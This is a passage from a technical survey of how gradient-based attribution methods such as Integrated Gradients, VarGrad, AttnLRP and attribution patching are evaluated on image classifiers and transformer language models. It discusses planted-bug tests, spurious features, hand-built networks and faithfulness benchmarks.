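Ordinary gradients thus satisfied the assumption on SVHN. DiffROAR was close to zero for three other convolutional networks. When 20 percent of the pixels remained, it was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG-11. Adversarial training raised DiffROAR to about 15 percentage points.

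On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues also multiplied each derivative by the sign of its input and ranked pixels by the result. For an ordinary ResNet-18, this signed ranking did better than ranking by the derivative's size when fewer than half of the pixels remained.

DiffROAR shares the original test's weaknesses. The new networks may learn different features, and the positions of the remaining pixels can reveal the class. Gradient maps from adversarially trained networks trace objects more clearly, so this leak could exaggerate their advantage. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but a network can probably still tell which pixels were replaced.

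### Is leakage the network's fault?

On BlockMNIST, the gradient may correctly measure how small changes to the input affect the output. In the five-position example, raising $x_4$ slightly would change the output as much as raising $x_3$, even though only $x_3$ holds the signal. Likewise, drawing part of a digit in the null block might change a network's output. Shah and colleagues agree that this seems natural in hindsight, but they worry that a user would think the network relied on the highlighted square.

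That defence applies to the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but Integrated Gradients and occlusion measure contribution, and they also leaked. They may have leaked because the null block does affect the logit. Setting the block to zero left the predictions unchanged, but a logit can change a lot without changing the predicted class.

The network might even have a good reason to use the null block. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the absence of a mark can be legitimate evidence. For example, a network could conclude that an image shows a 0 by checking that neither block contains a 1. They therefore count every region where a mark could appear as a correct place for attribution. By that standard, highlighting both blocks of BlockMNIST would not be an error.

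Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat leakage as a fault in the network and try to repair it. They edit one layer's weights so that an image with the distracting pattern produces the same internal activations as a cleaned version. They then measure leakage with Integrated Gradients:

| Network | Accuracy (percent) | Leakage |
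|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.17 | 3.597 |
| Further training on 20 cleaned images | 98.67 | 2.929 |
| Last layer edited, one cleaned image | 98.97 | 2.655 |
| Layer chosen by attribution, one cleaned image | 99.03 | 2.417 |

The best edit removed about a third of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests at least part of the leakage comes from the network. But this evidence is not independent, because Yang and colleagues also use a version of Integrated Gradients to choose which layer to edit.

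### Planted bugs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo and three colleagues, tested whether attributions help people find defects. The researchers randomized weights and also planted bugs in the training images, training labels and test images.

For the first bug, the researchers put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures correctly classified 97 percent of backgrounds that contained no animal. The researchers compared the attributions for this network with two reference maps, both of which give the animal no importance. The first weights the whole background equally, and the second weights it by the method's own attribution for the background alone.

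For the test-image bug, they gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, and compared its attributions with those of a network trained on clothing. The table shows both experiments:

| Method | Background, equal weights (SSIM) | Background, own weights (SSIM) | Wrong network (SSIM) | Wrong network (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
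| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The paper concludes that all the methods detected the background. For VarGrad, that depends entirely on the reference map, since it is almost the worst of the 15 methods tested by the first map and the best by the second. A likely reason is that VarGrad's maps are dark except for a few bright spots. They then look nothing like a uniformly bright background, but agree closely with another mostly dark map. The same effect could explain VarGrad's similarity of 0.92 between the right and the wrong network. (The paper describes SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of SmoothGrad, not the average of squared gradients, so its row may be for a different method.)

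In the clothing experiment, the gradient maps of the two networks looked alike, although their rankings of the pixels were unrelated.

For the label bug, the researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels. They compared the attributions for a mislabelled picture with those from a network trained on its correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so they concluded that attributions might not help to find wrong labels. But the network's training accuracy was only 93.2 percent. If the researchers measured accuracy against the flipped labels, up to two thirds of those labels could be among the network's errors. The network would have ignored the wrong labels for those pictures, and similar attributions would be correct.

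In the user study, 54 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend), using attribution maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Classifiers without bugs got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods, and those that relied on the background got 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Participants rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because the predictions were wrong.

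### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

We can't infer which features a network uses just from knowing what its images contain. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the bird and dog pictures and found that it was accurate with only the animal, with only the background, and with both. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone therefore doesn't prove that the animal should get a score of zero. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) planted relevant objects at the centre and edge of each image, and their trained network reached 100 percent accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre.

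Zhou and colleagues close this gap by making the original content useless. They take photographs of two bird species, assign new labels at random, and then add a watermark, blur or other change to every image with a positive label. Without the added change, no classifier can expect more than 50 percent accuracy, so a network that scores over 95 percent must rely on it. A correct attribution should then place nearly all of its weight in the region $F$ where the change can occur:

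$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |E_i|}{\sum_i |E_i|}$$

Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 percent accuracy. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all had shares well below 100 percent. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

A share near 1 is a strict requirement for a noisy map. If the planted region covers 5 percent of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the rest, the region stands out clearly but holds only 34 percent of the total attribution. A low share therefore shows that a map contains a lot of irrelevant attribution, but a user might still notice the planted feature.

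Another solution is to test whether the network responds to the feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images in which a feature such as a hospital tag marked one class. They added the tag to images that each network had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. They classified networks that switched more than 85 percent of the time as relying on the tag, and those that switched less than 10 percent of the time as normal.

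The table shows how similar each method's map for a tagged image was to a map that highlights only the tag, as measured by SSIM:

| Method | Hand X-rays, relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
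| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All the values may be high partly because the area around the tag is dark in both maps. More importantly, the two kinds of network are hard to tell apart. On dog breeds, the gradient map of the normal network was even closer to the tag-only map. A bright tag in an attribution is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the tag. All four methods also struggled to reveal reliance on a blurred background.

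In a study with 200 people, those who used SmoothGrad gave defective networks a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not they had been warned about possible spurious features. People who saw only predictions gave them a median of 4. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal spurious features that the user doesn't know about.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) makes a weaker assumption than these studies. It compares pairs of networks or inputs for which a feature should be more important in one than in the other, without specifying the correct scores. Zhou and colleagues object that even this assumption can fail, because one of the comparisons relies on a network using an object that predicts the background class, when the network could use the background instead.

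### Networks built by hand

Choosing a network's weights by hand is the surest way to know what it uses. Zhang and colleagues built a convolutional network that counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common colour. Each pixel of the winning colour adds the same amount to that colour's logit, each pixel of a competing colour lowers the winning colour's probability, and the background has no effect.

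Integrated Gradients failed the test with the usual black baseline but passed with a baseline of the true background colour, a very dark grey. This baseline guarantees that background pixels score zero. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that count in favour of a class. DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check tests that insert pixels without retraining. They ranked attribution methods once by such a test and once by the known correct scores. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42, and it fell to 0.02 when they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours.

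*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to a set of small tests that each isolate one behaviour. In one test, a value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would. Gradient times input can't pass this test because it scores every zero input as zero. Another test contains features that add the same amount to every class's logit and so should score zero. Running the tests on common methods revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one of those methods.

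Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may behave differently from hand-built ones. Lee and colleagues therefore include trained versions of their networks for comparison.

Papers from 2026 still differ on where the correct scores should come from. *AGOP-IxG* derives them from synthetic tables with linear, sparse nonlinear and interacting features. Its new variant of gradient times input put the smallest share of attribution on pure noise features in every synthetic test. This is useful if the trained model ignores the noise, but if the model has learned some of it, those features should get nonzero scores. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines importance by intervention, so the reference scores depend on how the model responds. This removes the need to assume that the model learned the planted rule, but the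 scores then also depend on which intervention is chosen.

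## Attribution in transformers and language models

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The list has 768 entries in the standard version of BERT, so a gradient gives each token 768 scores, which the user has to combine into one. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) points out that individual entries carry no particular meaning, unlike the brightness of a pixel.

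The way the scores are combined can change the ranking. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reduces a token's gradient to its L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) or its L2 norm (the length of the vector). *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) adds up the squares. With gradient times input, the user can simply add up the scores of all the entries. Here are two tokens with embeddings of only two numbers:

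| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (3, 5) | 8 | 5.8 | 1 |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.2 | 5 |

Both norms rank token A first, but gradient times input ranks token B first. Norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a token counts for or against the output.

Even a linear model is harder for these methods when the input is text. Take a classifier that applies the same weights $w$ to every token's embedding $e_i$ and adds up the results:

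$$f = \sum_i w \cdot e_i$$

The gradient for every token is $w$, so "the" and "wonderful" get the same score. SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared also give all tokens equal scores, and VarGrad gives them all zero. Taking the variance of gradient times input ranked the features of the four-variable model correctly, but here it gives every token $\sigma^2 \|w\|^2$. Only gradient times input itself and Integrated Gradients give the words different scores, because the words differ only in their embeddings and these two scores depend on the embeddings. The equal scores correctly measure sensitivity to small changes in an embedding, but editing a text replaces whole words.

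*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found something similar in an LSTM, an older type of language model. The ordinary gradients were tiny and about the same size for several words. Integrated Gradients attributed the prediction of "than" to the word "more" just before it. The paper gives saturation as the cause.

Text has no natural baseline for Integrated Gradients, since the usual vector of zeros is not a word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) object in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that the points on the straight line between the baseline and the input don't correspond to real text either. They replace the line with a path through points close to actual words. Noisy copies of the input also don't correspond to real text, so *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution* averages gradients over similar texts instead.

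### Why attention and layer normalization disturb the scores

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass information between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every token it can attend to. A softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. The same embeddings can therefore affect the output in three ways, as queries, keys and values.

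Gradient times input counts such products more than once. For $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, the output is 24, but each factor gets a score of 24, which makes 72 in total. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the error for an attention head. If $R$ is gradient times input, $x_i$ are the tokens the head reads, $x'_j$ the tokens that supply the queries and $y_j$ the outputs, then

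$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $q$ is the query-key score before the softmax, and the covariance is across tokens, weighted by attention. This form assumes that $q$ and $x$ both average to zero under those weights. The last term is the error, which is usually not zero because the head computes $q$ from the tokens themselves.

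Layer normalization does more damage. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole list by a constant doesn't change the result. The sum of gradient times input measures the response to exactly that kind of change, so it is zero. For the list $(1, 2, 6)$, the third output is 1.39, and its scores are:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
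| Gradient times input | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Same, with the standard deviation held constant | −0.15 | −0.31 | 1.85 | 1.39 |

Software adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the total score remains.

Ali and colleagues' remedy, shown in the second row of the table, is to treat the standard deviation and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, then compute gradient times input as usual. The scores then add up properly, but they leave out the effect of queries and keys on where a head attends.

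### What AttnLRP changes

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. Their method is a form of LRP. In a language model, it amounts to gradient times input with a few altered derivatives:

| Operation | Gradient times input | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the standard deviation | true derivative | constant | constant |
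| Attention weights times values | full signal to both | values only | half to each |
| Softmax | true derivative | skipped | true derivative |
| Queries times keys | full signal to both | skipped | half to each |
| Activation function $\phi(z)$ | $\phi'(z)$ | $\phi'(z)$ | $\phi(z)/z$ |

Halving the signal corrects the double counting in products of two factors. The softmax keeps its true derivative, so some relevance is still lost there. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the input.

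They tested the method on LLaMa 2 (7 billion parameters) by replacing tokens from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. On Mixtral and Flan-T5, they counted how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer to a reading question.

| Method | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
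|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best score in every column, though a method that weights attention by its gradient tied it at 0.94 on Flan-T5. SmoothGrad was clearly worse than random on Wikipedia. Integrated Gradients beat gradient times input on three of the four tests but did much worse on Flan-T5, so a ranking from one language model may not hold for another. The question test assumes that the model uses only the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true.

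AttnLRP is not implementation invariant. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3 = 2 \times 3 \times 4$. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so it gives $(6, 6, 12)$ if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ and $(12, 6, 6)$ if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives $(8, 8, 8)$ either way. The paper also compares two versions of a small attention network without a softmax, which compute the same function in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, and those of Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 1.

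A later study by You and colleagues compared attributions on BERT with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is hidden. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for Ali and colleagues' method, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, Ali and colleagues' method and AttnLRP were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The researchers conclude that sending relevance through the softmax causes much of AttnLRP's error.

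Leave-one-out is a debatable standard, however. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", hiding either word may barely change the prediction. When You and colleagues removed tokens one at a time in order of their scores, AttnLRP beat leave-one-out, 0.83 to 0.78 on the short reviews and 6.36 to 3.14 on the long ones. They also divided each set of scores by its sum before computing correlations. A negative sum reverses every sign, which could account for some of the near-zero averages.

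AttnLRP and its predecessors also leave out the encoding of each token's position, according to *Revisiting LRP*, and lose part of the relevance there.

### A flat region and the second derivative

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that language models need second derivatives because gradients can vanish where the input still matters. Their example is

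$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

At $(0, 0)$, the ReLU's input is −2, so the output and both derivatives are 0. At $(2.1, 0)$ the output is 0.1, so $x_1$ can affect the output. Integrated Gradients also gives zero at $(0, 0)$ if the baseline is $(-1, -1)$, because the ReLU is off along the whole line between the two points.

The zero from Integrated Gradients is correct for that baseline because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to explain. With a baseline of $(3, 0)$, where the output is 1, the scores are $(-1, 0)$.

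Second derivatives don't help in this example, because they are also zero in the flat region. A smooth activation function has nearly the same problem. For $\log(1 + e^z)$ at $z = -10$, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. Wide noise works better, as it did for the saturated function. With $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad gives each feature 0.08 and VarGrad gives 0.07. Second derivatives do help at the top or bottom of a curve, such as $x^2$ at 0, where the slope is zero but the curvature isn't.

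HETA combines three quantities for each token $i$:

$$E_i = M_i \, (\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ traces attention from the token to the word being predicted. $S_i$ measures the curvature of that word's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the token is masked. Pramanik and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

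HETA's curvature term, $S_i$, is closely related to VarGrad. For small noise, VarGrad adds up the squares of a feature's second derivatives, while $S_i$ is meant to add up their absolute values. Both are zero in a linear model, so HETA relies on masking there. The paper's formal definition of $S_i$ includes interactions between tokens, but the published estimate leaves them out because it uses only derivatives within a token's own embedding.

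The experiments covered GPT-J, Phi-3, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5. One measure, Soft-NC, perturbs the input according to the attribution and records how far the predictions shift. The table shows Soft-NC results for LongRA, a dataset that puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The other measure, DSA, uses 2,000 passages that join part of a story to a science text, followed by a question about the science. DSA is the attribution on the science text minus the attribution on the story.

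| Method | Soft-NC, GPT-J | Soft-NC, Llama | DSA, GPT-J | DSA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 0.13 | −0.34 | −0.28 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 | 1.55 | 3.60 | 3.78 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 9.9 | 4.80 | 5.10 |

ReAgent, which doesn't use gradients, had the second-best DSA. HETA's lead is large, but the DSA figures don't fit the paper's definition. After scaling, HETA's scores for a passage should be nonnegative and sum to 1, so its DSA shouldn't exceed 1. HETA also masks each token to compute its score, which gives it an advantage in a test that perturbs tokens. The comparison did not include gradient times input or AttnLRP, so it shows little about whether second derivatives improve on a well-designed first-order method.

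### Scores for attention heads

Gradients can also score a model's internal parts, such as attention heads and the small networks between attention layers, called MLP blocks. Here the user can choose a more natural baseline, a second prompt that differs in one relevant respect. If a part's output is $h(b)$ on the original prompt and $h(s)$ on the second, its score is

$$E_h = \big(h(b) - h(s)\big) \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}$$

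Researchers who study the internals of language models call this attribution patching. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classes it, along with gradient times input, as a first-order method. It approximates the effect of replacing $h(b)$ with $h(s)$, and anyone can check the approximation by making the replacement and running the model.

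*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) applied this kind of check to a simpler score, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights of each part of the model. The models were transformers with four layers, 16 heads and four MLP blocks. They learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, and Ye tested them on lists of eight to eleven. To measure each part's real importance, Ye replaced the part's output with its average output and recorded how much accuracy fell.

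| Task | Training runs | Mean rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Sorting | 10 | 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.64 |

Replacing outputs with zeros gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34. In sorting, the gradient overestimated the importance of heads in the second layer, where it averaged 0.172, and underestimated it in the last layer, where it averaged 0.052. Ranking heads only within their own layer might therefore remove some of the error.

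Ye calls the underrated parts "hidden heroes" and the overrated ones "gradient bloats". On the reversal task, removing two heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for removing two bloats. On the sorting task, removing heroes lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, compared with 25.4 for bloats.

The bloats compensate for each other. Removing one at a time on sorting lowered performance by 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the single removals predict, which overstates the effect because the prediction should grow with the number of parts removed. For three parts it would be 9.3 points, and the ratio would be about 5. The interaction is still strong, and it partly supports the gradient's scores. Suppose the right answer wins by a margin of 2, and two heads each contribute 1. Removing either head leaves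 the answer right, but removing both leaves a tie. The gradient gives both heads a high score, which would be counted as an error if heads were tested only one at a time.

This experiment doesn't test attribution patching, because a weight gradient measures sensitivity, while removing a part measures its contribution. Ye chose the weight gradient because it is commonly used to decide which parts of a network to delete.

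### Gradient times input on arithmetic

A comparison on larger models does include gradient times input. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, used a public benchmark in which each method ranks a model's heads and MLP blocks. The test keeps the top $k$ parts as they are on the original prompt and gives the others their values from the second prompt. If $L(k)$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the second prompt's answer, and $n$ is the number of parts, the model's recovered performance is

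$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{L(k) - L(0)}{L(n) - L(0)}$$

The final score, CPR, is the area under this curve as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1 to 100 percent. A random order scores about 0.25, because performance stays near 0 until half the parts are kept, and a straight line connects that point to 1 at 100 percent. Scores can exceed 1 because leaving out parts that favour the other answer can make $L(k)$ larger than in the complete model.

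The table shows results on the benchmark's validation set for addition and subtraction with Llama-3.1-8B, and the average over all 12 combinations of task and model:

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| Integrated Gradients, 30 steps | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.29 |
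| Expected Gradients | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| RelP | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 1.67 | 1.54 | 2.06 |

On arithmetic, gradient times input is hardly better than a random order, because the gradient at the original prompt is a poor guide to how the output changes between that prompt and the other one. Computing time doesn't explain the result, since Expected Gradients also uses one backward pass per example and matches Integrated Gradients with ten steps. It does so by taking the gradient at a random point between the two prompts. Integrated Gradients itself improves sharply from five steps to ten, which shows that too coarse a sum can make it inaccurate.

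RelP treats attention weights as constants, as Ali et al. do, and does far worse than AttnLRP on this test. The preference of You et al. for leaving out the softmax therefore doesn't hold here. Arora et al. found that the results of the weak gradient methods differed from those of their own method mainly for MLP blocks and much less for attention heads.

Matryoshka Attribution trains its scores to preserve the original answer for randomly chosen values of $k$. It outperforms the other methods partly because its training objective is close to what the benchmark measures.

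Real interventions didn't provide a single standard either. Ranking parts by the effect of putting each one's value from the second prompt into the original run scored 1.21 on addition. Ranking them by the effect of restoring each one's original value in the second run scored 0.25, no better than chance. The two rankings can differ because a part may be necessary for the answer but unable to produce it alone.

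### Randomized weights and VarGrad on text

Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran a weight randomization test on BERT in 2021, but no one seems to have published such a test on a language model that generates text. Binder and colleagues note that the same method can perform very differently on this test when the model and task change, so the BERT result may not carry over to text-generating models.

In recent tests on vision transformers, the "fully randomized" model in *Playing the Network Backward* kept its trained query, key and value projections, layer normalization and position embeddings. Some of the similarity that remained between the maps may come from those parts.

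A test on a generative model would also have to account for the embeddings. Gradient times input multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding, so a token with an unusually long embedding vector can keep a high score even if the gradients are random. A fair control would multiply the same embeddings by random vectors, as Sundararajan and Taly did with images of handwritten digits.

VarGrad seems to be untested on text. Achtibat and colleagues included SmoothGrad but not VarGrad. So did *GrAInS* (2025), which uses token attributions to steer a model's output and found Integrated Gradients more reliable than the gradient or SmoothGrad. The closest experiment is a stability test by Pramanik and colleagues. They add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, recompute the attributions and average the standard deviation of each token's score, counting a low value as good. VarGrad is the variance of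 each entry of the plain gradient under the same kind of noise, but it treats high variance as a sign of importance rather than a defect.
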